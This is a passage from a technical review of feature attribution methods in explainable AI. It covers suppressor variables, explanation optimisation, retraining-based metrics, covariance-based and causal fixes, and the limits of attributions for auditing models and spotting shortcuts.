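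The robustness criterion also favours a questionable method. On three of the five networks in the robustness test, guided backpropagation was the most robust single method, with a sensitivity of 0.48 on ResNet18 compared with 0.96 for the plain gradient. Yet its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers. A map that ignores the network can be very stable, so optimising for robustness alone gives no reason to assign it a low weight. Decker and colleagues warn that a "uniform weakness" of the methods may carry over to the average, and recommend combining diverse methods.

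### Trading properties against each other

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, optimise the scores without starting from existing attributions. Their framework, Property Optimized Explanations (POE), sums several losses, with weights chosen by the user.

| Property | Loss | The loss is zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | squared distance between the scores and the gradient | the scores equal the gradient at every input |
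| Robustness | squared distances between the explanations of similar inputs | similar inputs have the same explanation |
| Smoothness | squared differences between the scores of similar features | similar features, such as neighbouring pixels, have equal scores |
| Complexity | sum of the absolute scores | every score is zero |

These properties conflict. If faithfulness is perfect, the explanation is the gradient, and if robustness is perfect across all inputs, the explanation never changes. Both can hold only if the gradient never changes, which means the model is linear. Tadesse and colleagues conclude that nobody can maximise all four properties for a nonlinear model. Even a linear model can still have nonzero losses. The loan formula has a gradient of +2 and −3 everywhere, so its complexity loss is 5 per applicant, and it also has a smoothness loss if income and debt count as similar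 features. All four losses would be zero only for a model whose output never changes.

The quadratic model x² − x shows what a compromise looks like. Its slope is −1 at x = 0 and +1 at x = 1. If we explain both points and give robustness a weight of λ, the loss is

(e₀ + 1)² + (e₁ − 1)² + λ(e₀ − e₁)²

and the best scores are −1/(1 + 2λ) and +1/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 0 they are the true slopes. With λ = 2 they shrink to −0.2 and +0.2, and as λ grows further they approach zero at both points. A reader would then conclude that x hardly matters, although the output falls with x at one point and rises with it at the other. This is the danger of demanding robustness when the model itself is unstable. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) similarly warns that robustness tests can blame an explanation for a fault of the model.

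If the user knows in advance which inputs need explaining, minimising the first three losses is again a quadratic program. New inputs are harder, because their explanations must also be consistent with those of all the inputs around them. For these, Tadesse and colleagues use Gaussian process regression, a method for estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements. They treat the ideal explanation as the unknown function and each gradient as a noisy measurement of it. The robustness and smoothness requirements become assumptions about the function. They prove that the most probable function approaches the optimal explanation as the number of measured gradients grows.

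In the reported tests, POE could reach the whole range of optimal compromises between faithfulness and robustness, while SmoothGrad and LIME often could not. A cubic function shows why adjusting SmoothGrad's noise level is an unreliable substitute for optimising the explanation directly. The slope of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over noisy copies of x with standard deviation δ gives 3x² + 3δ². More noise raises the score by the same amount at every input, which makes the explanations less faithful. It doesn't make them more robust, because the differences between them stay the same.

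A user who wants robust explanations must still choose among several definitions of robustness. Raedler, Tadesse and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Explanations*, kept the faithfulness loss the same, varied the robustness metric, and were surprised to find that the resulting explanations could differ greatly, especially with many features. They attribute this to metrics that score a whole set of explanations at once, which can allow neighbouring inputs to have inconsistent explanations.

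For example, suppose a feature's scores at four neighbouring inputs are 1, 1, 3 and 3 in one case, and 1, 3, 1 and 3 in another. If the metric adds up the squared differences over all pairs of inputs with equal weight, the total is 16 in both cases, even though the second set of scores jumps at every step. Tadesse and colleagues used equal weights in their experiments with simple functions, though their framework also allows nearby pairs to count for more.

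### A perfect score keeps the suppressor

Optimisation can remove a failure only if the loss is higher for explanations that have it. For the classifier with one informative feature, x₁, and one suppressor, x₂, the faithfulness loss in POE is

(e₁ − 0.70)² + (e₂ + 0.71)²

Only the weight vector, (0.70, −0.71), has a loss of zero. An explanation with the SAP would assign the suppressor a score of zero, which raises the loss to at least 0.71² ≈ 0.50. Infidelity has the same optimum. On a linear model, changing the input by I changes the output by I · w, so only the weights predict every such change.

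The other properties in POE don't help. The classifier's gradient is the same everywhere, so robustness is already perfect. A smoothness loss that treats the two features as similar pulls both scores towards their average, which is almost zero, so the informative feature's score shrinks as much as the suppressor's. A complexity loss shrinks both scores by the same amount, and x₁ reaches zero first because its weight is slightly smaller.

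The result is worse under another of POE's definitions of faithfulness, which requires only that e · x equal the output. For the input (0.2, 1.0), the output is −0.57, so any scores with 0.2e₁ + 1.0e₂ = −0.57 are perfectly faithful. The simplest, with the smallest sum of absolute scores, are e₁ = 0 and e₂ = −0.57. An optimiser searching for a faithful and simple explanation of this one prediction would therefore attribute the whole output to the second feature, which is unrelated to the target.

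Metrics that delete features favour the suppressor too. The classifier correctly predicts −1 for this input, so its score for that class is 0.57. We delete a feature by setting it to its average, which is zero. Deleting x₂ lowers the score to −0.14 and flips the decision, while deleting x₁ raises the score to 0.71.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressor first | (0 + 0.71 + 0.57) / 3 = 0.43 | (0.57 − 0.14 + 0) / 3 = 0.14 |
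| Informative feature first | (0 − 0.14 + 0.57) / 3 = 0.14 | (0.57 + 0.71 + 0) / 3 = 0.43 |

Zhou and Shah's beam search would therefore put the suppressor first here. Over the whole dataset, deleting x₁ reduces accuracy more, from 97% to 50%. But deleting the suppressor still reduces accuracy to 87%, so a metric based on accuracy would also count it as important.

Averaging can't remove the suppressor's score either. The gradient and LIME both return the model's weights, so any average of the two does too. Adding Integrated Gradients, LRP or SHAP doesn't help, because their scores for the suppressor all lie between −0.71 and −0.37, and so does any average. The user would have to include a method that gives suppressors a score of zero, such as the Pattern approach, but minimising infidelity would then assign that method a low weight.

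The earlier pair of datasets showed that the best classifier can have the same formula whether x₂ is a suppressor or carries information about the target. A loss that depends only on the formula and the input then has the same optimum in both cases, so changing its properties or weights cannot distinguish them.

### Explanations that signal the answer

Optimisation can also create a failure that the original methods don't have. Some explanation methods train two neural networks together. The selector takes the whole input and chooses a few features, and the predictor predicts the target from only those features. Training favours selections that lead to accurate predictions with few features, with the aim of finding the most informative ones. After training, explaining a new input takes only one pass through the selector.

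Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that the two networks can learn a code instead. They allowed one such method, L2X, to select a single pixel from each picture of a handwritten digit. The predictor then identified the digit with 96% accuracy, although a single pixel's brightness can't contain that much information about a digit. For example, the selector could choose pixel 1 for every picture of a one, pixel 2 for every two, and so on. The selector would in effect be classifying the picture itself, and the predictor could work out the digit from the pixel's position while ignoring its brightness.

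They prove that such codes are optimal when the features fully determine the target, there are at least as many features as classes, and the loss penalises each selected feature. The best solution then selects at most one feature per input. Better training makes this problem worse because it brings the networks closer to the optimum.

These methods can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Suppose doctors estimate a patient's risk from a heart scan if troponin, a marker of heart injury, is high, and from a chest X-ray otherwise. The selector can read the troponin level and select only the scan or the X-ray. The predictor can then infer from that choice whether troponin was high, so the explanation leaves troponin out.

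To detect codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs from which they have hidden features at random. A random selection contains no code, so the evaluator can learn only from the values of the visible features. Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way, and its selector then has to choose features whose values are informative. These are the results on handwritten digits, including BASE-X, a control that resembles REAL-X but trains both networks together:

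| Method | Accuracy with the method's own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is hardly better than guessing. Two radiologists also ranked the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

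REAL-X removes the code but not the suppressor. It aims to find the smallest set of features that predicts the target as well as all the features together. In the two-feature problem, a selector that succeeds has to include x₂, because its values really do improve the prediction, as EVAL-X scores would show.

Encoding is less of a danger for beam search because the model it explains is fixed and can't learn a code. The danger returns when someone trains a new model to evaluate the explanations.

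### Metrics that retrain the model

Deleting features produces inputs unlike the training data, which many researchers have tried to fix by retraining the model. In remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and others introduced in 2019, the evaluator deletes the top-ranked features from every image in the dataset and retrains the model. A large fall in accuracy counts in favour of the explanation. Hooker and others found that many popular attribution methods did no better than random rankings.

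Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that this verdict is partly an artefact of how ROAR treats negative scores. ROAR deletes the features with the highest scores first, so features with large negative scores remain, and these may contain a lot of information. For example, in a picture of a kite, parts of the kite can have negative scores and remain visible, and the retrained network learns to recognise kites from them.

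A feature can get a negative score even if it is evidence for the correct class. Suppose that without the feature, a network gives each of two classes a raw score of 0, and so a probability of 50%. The feature adds 1 to the correct class's score and 3 to the other's. The probability of the correct class falls to e¹ / (e¹ + e³), or about 12%, so the feature's attribution for this probability is negative.

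Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features, deleting the rest and retraining the network. An explanation does well if the retrained network remains accurate. They also retrain only the last layer, on a tenth of the images, which makes the evaluation about 100 times faster. On three small image datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random under ROAR. When the top-ranked features were kept instead, Integrated Gradients consistently came first.

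On ImageNet, however, Integrated Gradients did barely better than random for the SwinT transformer, while a version that averages over noisy paths did well. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects may cancel along the straight path from the baseline. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², the slopes are zero at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both features score zero.

The case for the new metric depends partly on theory that ranks Integrated Gradients above the other two methods, and the metric reproduces that ranking. This is a weak test because deleted pixels are set to the baseline value that Integrated Gradients uses, which favours that method. The new metric may also be vulnerable to codes. Jethani and colleagues point out that a model retrained under ROAR can learn a code from the pattern of deleted features, and the same can happen when the evaluator keeps features. L2X's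 predictor reached 96% accuracy while seeing only the selected pixel, much as a retrained network would see only the top-ranked feature. Retraining only the last layer might make codes harder to learn.

Keeping features treats suppressors better in one respect. If the evaluator keeps only x₂ in the two-feature problem, retraining cannot raise accuracy above 50%, so the suppressor gets no credit. But if we add a third feature of pure noise and keep two of the three, x₁ and x₂ give 97% accuracy, while x₁ and the noise give only 87%. The best-scoring explanation again ranks the suppressor among the important features.

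Rawal and colleagues' metric, AXE, requires neither retraining nor artificial inputs. For each input, it takes the top-ranked features, finds the real cases with the most similar values of those features, and checks whether the model's predictions for these cases match its prediction for the input. They tested AXE on models that discriminated by race or sex but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use, so that these methods would highlight a harmless feature. AXE scored the explanation that highlighted race or sex higher in all ten tests. A metric that alters the top-ranked feature did so in seven, and one that alters the unimportant features did so in three.

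AXE has the same mixed record with suppressors. In the two-feature problem, x₂ alone carries no information about the classifier's output, so AXE credits it only when x₁ is also in the explanation. AXE can also credit a feature the model doesn't use, such as the tax bill in the earlier bank example, which predicts the output as well as income does.

### When direct optimisation helps

Optimising an explanation works when the loss measures what the user needs to know. The refused applicant wanted to know how her score would change if she earned between $35,000 and $45,000. We can turn this into a loss by averaging, over that range, the squared difference between the model's output and

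3 + e × (income − 4), with income in tens of thousands of dollars

The best value of e is +1 for loan model A, −1 for model B and 0 for model C, and all three values are correct. SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave −2 for all three models. The random-guessing theorem doesn't apply, because the optimised score is not complete and depends only on the model's behaviour in the range she asked about.

Optimising over a range can also improve on the plain gradient. For the earlier function with a small ripple, the gradient at x = 1 was +1, but the line that best fits the function over a realistic range has a slope close to −1. A large remaining loss also shows that the model bends too much within the range for a single number to describe it, so the user knows not to rely on the score.

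The search can also target the features that could most easily change a decision. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) describes a method, EVA, that is optimal from a certain stage onwards on a metric for this. For each k, the metric measures the smallest change to the k top-ranked features that alters the prediction. EVA suits someone who wants to know where a classifier is easiest to fool, and for that purpose the explanation should include suppressors.

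Different tasks call for different properties, according to user studies that Tadesse and colleagues cite. People checking whether models broke rules did better with faithful explanations, even complicated ones. Robust explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour in new cases, and smooth ones helped them detect biases. These findings support letting users choose the balance between these properties, if they know which task they are doing. The findings don't show that smooth or robust scores are correct. A smooth map can still highlight a watermark that the network hasn't learned to use.

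## Which changes to the method or the data remove the failure?

Tuning and direct optimisation left the suppressor with a large score because neither added information about how the features vary together. Haufe and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a model's behaviour meaningfully without knowing the correlations or causal relations in its training data. Several redesigned methods use this knowledge. Another approach changes the data so that the model has less correlated noise to cancel.

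### Replacing weights with covariances

The Pattern method, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, scores each feature by how strongly it varies with the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

In the two-feature problem, the weights are 0.703 and −0.711 to three decimals. The variance of x₁ is 1 from the target plus 0.8 from the noise, the variance of x₂ is 0.5, and their covariance is 0.506. The scores are therefore

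a₁ = w₁ Var(x₁) + w₂ Cov(x₁, x₂) = 0.703 × 1.8 − 0.711 × 0.506 ≈ 0.91

a₂ = w₁ Cov(x₁, x₂) + w₂ Var(x₂) = 0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5 ≈ 0

The suppressor's score is exactly zero for any noise levels and any correlation. The best classifier has w₂ = −w₁·c·s₁/s₂, so

a₂ = w₁·c·s₁·s₂ − w₁·(c·s₁/s₂)·s₂² = 0

The classifier subtracts just enough of x₂ to remove the noise that the two features share, so its output no longer varies with x₂. (Wilming and colleagues print a smaller score for x₁, 0.20 with these numbers, because they leave out the variance that comes from the target. This doesn't affect the suppressor's zero.)

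Pattern also distinguishes the two datasets that methods based only on the formula could not. When x₂ carries information about the target, the best weights are again 0.70 and −0.71, but the covariances differ, and Pattern scores x₁ at 1.72 and x₂ at −1.08.

For the best linear model, these scores are proportional to each feature's covariance with the target, which can be calculated without a model. When the model is imperfect, the scores are no longer proportional to these covariances, and Pattern can break the SAP. Suppose a model uses only x₁, so f(x) = x₁. Its output still contains noise that is correlated with x₂, so x₂ gets a score of 0.51, even though the model doesn't use x₂ and x₂ is independent of the target.

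Brain researchers widely use Pattern, which they call the Haufe transformation. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* applies it to a model that predicts age from brain connectivity. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity but keeps only the size of each score, because class labels, regularisation and correlations between sources can influence its sign.

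Pattern gives each feature one score for the whole dataset, so it can't explain individual predictions. It also misses features that matter only in combination, such as the two coins in the earlier "exclusive or" example, neither of which covaries with their product.

A deep network has no single set of weights to replace, so PatternNet, by Kindermans and others, estimates a pattern for every neuron from the training data and uses these patterns instead of the weights when it passes the output back through the network. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* notes that PatternNet has shown weaknesses on the non-linear tasks in XAI-TRIS.

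### Patterns for additive models

PatternGAM, the method that Clark and colleagues propose for GAMs, applies the same idea to curves. It measures how each feature's curve varies with the sum of all the curves, which is g(ŷ) for a prediction ŷ:

aᵢ = Cov(fᵢ(xᵢ), g(ŷ)) / Var(g(ŷ))

In the blood pressure example, the sum of the curves is the excess over the normal reading for the patient's age. This excess doesn't vary with age, so age gets a score of zero even though its curve slopes downwards. Blood pressure equals 100 plus half the age plus the excess, so its covariance with the excess is the variance of the excess, and blood pressure gets a score of 1.

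These scores are hard to compare across features because the curves can have arbitrary scales. Clark and colleagues therefore also fit a separate logistic regression for each feature, which predicts the target from the height of that feature's curve alone. This gives a new curve:

new fᵢ(xᵢ) = bᵢ × fᵢ(xᵢ) + dᵢ

For age, b is zero and the new curve is flat. For a negative suppressor, which the model uses in the wrong direction, b is negative and flips the curve to the correct direction. Because the regression uses the real target, the new curves also avoid Pattern's problem with imperfect models.

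PatternGAM can stretch, flatten or flip a feature's curve but can't change its shape. If the GAM doesn't use an informative feature, that feature's curve is flat, and PatternGAM leaves it flat. Features that matter only in combination need a joint term. In the coin example, a GAM with a term for the pair can learn the product, and the covariance formula gives that term a score of 1, but a GAM with only single-feature curves can't learn the task at all.

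On XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues report that PatternGAM improves significantly on popular attribution methods and on reading the original curves. Their metric, a version of the earth mover's distance, doesn't penalise missed features. This is fair to models that need only part of a shape, but it means the results don't measure how often PatternGAM misses informative features.

### Patterns around a single prediction

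PatternLocal, by Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, explains single predictions of any model. It has four steps:

1. Simplify the input if necessary, for example by grouping pixels into superpixels.
2. Fit a linear model with weights w around the input, using LIME, KernelSHAP or the gradient.
3. Apply this linear model to real cases from the training data, which gives each case an output ỹ = w · x. Cases close to the input count for more.
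4. Regress the features on ỹ, which means finding the scores a for which a × ỹ comes closest to the features of the weighted cases.

With a penalty λ that keeps the scores small and stable, the solution is

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where the covariance and variance use the weighted cases. LIME works with artificial copies of the input, so the correlations in the data enter only at the third step. The regression uses ỹ rather than the true target because the target would explain the task and not the model.

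Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen illustrate the method with an "exclusive or" that includes a suppressor. Two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance, d, are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The target is +1 if the signals have the same sign and −1 otherwise. The features are

x₁ = s₁ + d
x₂ = s₂ − d
x₃ = d

The best classifier recovers the signals and multiplies them, computing (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Take an input with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1. The slopes there are 1 for x₁, 2 for x₂ and 1 for x₃, so the gradient gives the suppressor as much credit as x₁. For PatternLocal, the output of the linear model is

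ỹ = x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = (s₁ + d) + 2(s₂ − d) + d = s₁ + 2s₂

The disturbance cancels, so x₃ has no covariance with ỹ. If both signals have a variance of 1 and λ is zero, the scores are 0.2 for x₁, 0.4 for x₂ and 0 for x₃. In a simulation with 2,500 cases, PatternLocal's scores for x₃ were almost zero, while LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all gave it substantial importance. PatternLocal also assigns importance to x₁ and x₂, which are informative only together. This technically violates the SAP, but it is more sensible than Pattern's scores of zero.

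However, the derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, which is correct only if the kernel is wide enough to weight every case about equally. The following figures are for the same input, a Gaussian kernel, and a disturbance with variance 1.

| Standard deviation of the kernel | Suppressor's score as a share of x₁'s score |
|---|---|
| very large | 0% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
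| close to 0 | 100% |

When the kernel is very narrow, the weighted cases vary about equally in every direction, whatever the correlations in the full dataset, so PatternLocal returns the linear model's original weights in different units. Removing the suppressor therefore requires a wide kernel, but a linear model can only describe a strongly curved model well within a narrow one.

PatternLocal also requires the suppressor's influence to be additive. In the secret message example, the sender transmits the message y as x₁ = y × x₂, and the receiver decodes it by multiplying x₁ by the key x₂. At (1, 1), both slopes of this product are 1, so ỹ = x₁ + x₂. Because the two features are independent and equally variable, PatternLocal gives the key as much credit as the transmission, even though the key is a suppressor.

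Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen note that PatternLocal needs representative training data near each input, which may be unavailable when the data are private or scarce. They also note that it assumes a feature means roughly the same thing in every case. This assumption is reasonable for standardised medical scans, but in holiday photographs the same pixel may show sky in one picture and a face in the next, so its covariances mean little. They advise users to treat the maps as suggestive rather than definitive, which fits the method's mixed results on brain lesions.

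### Decorrelating the data before training

If correlated noise causes the failure, one possible fix is to remove the correlations before training the model. Whitening does this by replacing the features with combinations of them that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether whitening improves attributions.

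They used the four XAI-TRIS tasks with 8 × 8 images and smoothed noise, and compared five transforms. Sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation change all the pixels at once while keeping each new pixel similar to the original. Cholesky whitening leaves the top-left pixel unchanged, then removes from each following pixel whatever the earlier ones predict. Partial regression keeps only the part of each pixel that the other pixels don't predict linearly. This doesn't necessarily make the pixels uncorrelated, so it is not whitening in the strict sense. As in the original XAI-TRIS study, they applied sixteen attribution methods to three types of model, which they trained separately on each version of the data.

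Averaged over all methods and tasks, the three transforms that change all the pixels at once brought both precision and the EMD score close to their levels on white noise. Cholesky whitening and partial regression helped less. The gains varied considerably between attribution methods and models, so a user can't assume that whitening will improve a particular combination.

The analysis of the two-feature problem gives almost the opposite ranking. Only partial regression leads to a classifier with a weight of zero on the second feature. With the usual numbers, the new features are

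new x₁ = x₁ − 1.01x₂
new x₂ = x₂ − 0.28x₁

The first feature is already the best classifier's output up to scale, so the classifier needs no other feature. But the system still subtracts the suppressor from x₁. It now does so before the model receives the data, so an attribution method applied to the model can't detect the subtraction. An engineer who saw a zero attribution for the second feature might wrongly conclude that the sensor recording x₂ could fail without consequences.

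Clark and colleagues expect the zero to disappear when there are more than two features, because each residual then depends on all the other features. This seems too pessimistic for the best linear classifier. Its weight on each residual is a positive multiple of the original feature's covariance with the target, which is zero for a suppressor, so the weight is also zero. The benchmark results may instead be weak because a pixel's neighbours almost determine its value in smoothed noise, which makes the residuals tiny and hard to estimate. Another possible reason is that three of the four tasks are non-linear.

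Sphering reduces the suppressor's weight but doesn't remove it. Measured per standard deviation of each feature, the second feature's weight is 53% of the first's before sphering and 39% afterwards. The new second feature mixes in some of x₁, so it carries information about the target and a non-zero score for it is correct. The mistake is to display this score at the original feature's position. Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection against suppressors, and note that these transforms remove only linear relationships. Whitening also can't help explain an existing model, because the model has to be trained on the transformed data.

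### Using causal knowledge

The cc-Shapley method of Martin and Haufe keeps the Shapley formula but changes what it means to know the other features. Conventional Shapley values use cases in which the other features happen to have certain values. cc-Shapley asks what would happen if someone set them to those values from outside, which causal researchers write as do(S). The contribution of feature j in the context of S is

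E[Y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

In the breakfast example, an observed glucose reading is evidence about both diabetes and breakfast. If a nurse had instead set the patient's glucose with an infusion, the reading would be evidence about neither, and learning what the patient ate would not change the probability of diabetes. In the causal graph, setting a variable removes all the arrows into it, so the variable can't connect two of its causes. Martin and Haufe use this to prove that a feature with no open path to the target always gets zero attribution.

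Their example assumes that 15% of patients have diabetes, that breakfasts contain an average of 60 units of carbohydrate with a standard deviation of 25, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose two patients both have a reading of 129. This is halfway between the average readings for healthy patients (109) and diabetic patients (149), so the reading alone leaves the probability of diabetes at 15%.

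| Carbohydrates eaten | Probability of diabetes | Shapley: carbohydrates | Shapley: glucose | cc-Shapley: carbohydrates | cc-Shapley: glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | almost 0% | −0.075 | −0.075 | 0 | −0.075 |
| 10 | 99.8% | +0.42 | +0.42 | 0 | +0.42 |

cc-Shapley still uses the information about breakfast, but it counts towards the glucose score, which is why the same reading gets −0.075 for one patient and +0.42 for the other. The scores are no longer complete. For the patient with the large breakfast, they add up to −0.075, while the probability of diabetes falls by 0.15.

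Earlier causal versions of the Shapley value don't solve this problem. One, do-Shapley, also sets the feature whose importance it measures. Changing a patient's glucose or breakfast doesn't change whether they already have diabetes, so both features get a score of zero. Another version uses the model's output in place of the target, and Martin and Haufe find that it again gives carbohydrates a negative score.

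cc-Shapley explains the data rather than a given model, because it uses the target itself. The analyst fits new models for every combination of feature and context, and doesn't use any model already in use, such as a hospital's. This may be what a scientist wants, but a developer checking a particular network needs a different method.

Martin and Haufe also tested cc-Shapley on 3,000 simulated linear systems with eight features. Where one feature was mainly a common effect of other variables, observing it changed the apparent importance of another feature, but setting its value did not. They then predicted the amount of the protein PKA from real measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph. A related protein, PKC, has a slight positive association with PKA, but its conventional Shapley values were mixed or negative, whereas cc-Shapley preserved the positive association.

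In the simulations, an algorithm was able to infer the causal graph from the data alone because the systems were linear and their noise was not normally distributed. In general, an analyst needs expert knowledge to draw the graph, and must assume that no hidden variable influences two of the variables in it. Martin and Haufe don't test what happens when the graph is wrong, but the breakfast example shows how serious an error can be.

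Suppose an analyst believes that breakfast affects glucose and that both affect the risk of diabetes. The causal graph for these beliefs has an arrow between every pair of variables, so no statistical test can reject it. The probability of diabetes after setting glucose to 129 is then an average over all breakfasts, about 35%. Learning that the patient ate 110 units of carbohydrates lowers it to almost zero, so carbohydrates get a score of about −0.17. The correct score is zero, so this error is more than twice as large as that of the conventional score, −0.075.

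An analyst without a causal graph can score each feature alone, which avoids suppressors but misses joint effects. Images are harder still, because a pixel's meaning changes from one picture to the next, so it has no stable place in a causal graph. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of features. Eight features have 1,024 combinations of feature and context, and 20 features have more than ten million.

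### Averaging over retrained models

Correlated features also cause a problem unrelated to suppressors. Suppose the tax bill in the bank's files is always 20% of income. The formulas 1 + 2 × income and 1 + 10 × tax then give every applicant the same score, and which one the bank's training produces may depend on chance. For the refused applicant, marginal SHAP gives income −2 and the tax bill 0 under the first formula, and the reverse under the second.

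Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can avoid this. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the attributions of the model it explains.
- It is stable if it is the same for every retrained version of the model.
- It is decisive if it always puts one of any two features above the other. (Caraker and colleagues call this "complete", but it is unrelated to attributions adding up.)

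To prove this, suppose one version of the model gives income a higher attribution than the tax bill, and another version does the reverse. A decisive ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both versions, which is unfaithful to the second. The same argument applies to any importance score, not just SHAP, if retraining the model can change the order of the features.

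How much the scores differ depends on the type of model. Lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. In a random forest, the differences shrink as the number of trees grows. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, and each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, so the feature that the first tree happens to choose keeps an advantage. Caraker and colleagues calculate that its attribution exceeds that of an equally good feature by a factor of

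1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 the formula gives 5.3, but in their experiments the factor was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

Feature rankings often change in practice. On a breast cancer dataset, the order of two correlated features reversed between retrained models 48% of the time. A survey of 77 public datasets found some instability in 68% of them.

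Their remedy, DASH, trains the model many times with different random seeds and averages each feature's absolute SHAP values. The bank could average the applicant's own scores in the same way. If half of the retrained models use income and half use the tax bill, each gets −1, which is also the answer that conditional SHAP gave for a single model. The price of a stable ranking is a tie. If two features do differ on average, the number of models needed to establish their order is about

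2.71 × (σ / Δ)²

where Δ is the average difference between their attributions and σ is how much that difference varies from one model to the next. If the difference is half as large as its variation, 11 models are enough. If the features are equally important, no number is. Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models, which brought the rate of reversals below 1%.

DASH suits a scientist who wants to know which features are useful for predicting repayment, because it is an accident of training that a single model relies on income rather than an equivalent tax bill. It doesn't suit the refused applicant, because if the bank uses the first formula, her score depends only on income. DASH's average would split the credit between income and the tax bill, which reflects models the bank doesn't use.

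Averaging over retrained models also does not remove the attribution to suppressors, because with enough data every retrained two-feature classifier gives x₂ a weight close to −0.71.

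## Can attributions still be used to oversee AI systems?

The repairs that work best, such as Pattern, cc-Shapley and DASH, need training data, a causal graph or the freedom to retrain the model. People who oversee AI systems often have none of these. A hospital that buys a diagnostic network gets a finished model, and a regulator may see only a bank's decisions and the explanations attached to them. Whether attributions help these people depends on what they want to know.

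| Question | What the attributions must guarantee | Do common methods guarantee it? | More direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output depend on a protected characteristic? | A score of zero only if the output never changes with the feature | No, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can give zero to a feature the model uses | Change the entry and run the model again |
| Has the model learned a shortcut? | High scores only for features that are associated with the target (the SAP) | No, most methods also credit suppressors | Test the model on data where the shortcut no longer works |
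| What would change this decision? | A positive score only if raising the feature raises the output | Not if they are complete and linear; the gradient does for small enough changes | Run the model with the new value |
| Is the explanation I received true? | Agreement with the model over a region that contains enough other cases to check | Rarely, if there are many features | Give the auditor access to the model |

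A direct test is usually better than an attribution, for example when checking how a model uses protected characteristics. To check whether a hiring model scores candidates differently because of their recorded sex, an employer can change that entry on each form, run the model again and compare the scores. An attribution is a poor substitute because it can depend on whether the programmer coded male as 0 or 1.

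Changing the entry doesn't detect indirect discrimination, such as when a model that never sees people's ethnicity disadvantages one group through their postcodes. To find this, the employer needs data on ethnicity to compare outcomes between groups, and EU law restricts the use of such data. But as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains, recent amendments let the providers and deployers of any AI system (the companies that supply it and those that use it) process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

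### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Direct tests only work if someone already suspects a problem. Nobody will test a model on images without a watermark unless they have thought of the watermark. Attributions are supposed to help by drawing attention to something the overseer hadn't considered.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a signal to the training images of one class, for example by pasting a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often it switched to the class trained with that signal. They called a model spurious if it switched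 more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal they tested.

They then computed attributions for tagged images and compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

| Method | Hands, spurious model | Hands, normal model | Dogs, spurious model | Dogs, normal model |
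|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlight the tag in the spurious models, so they can help confirm a suspicion that a model relies on it. But they also highlight the tag in models that don't rely on it, as in the watermark study. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient matches the ideal map better in the normal model than in the spurious one.

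Someone who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged images to inspect. On untagged hand X-rays, the maps from the spurious and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown shortcut. The similarity scores aren't quite enough to support this, because the researchers' scale classes 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. But an engineer with only one model has no normal model to compare it with, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. When the shortcut was a blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even if the user knew what to look for.

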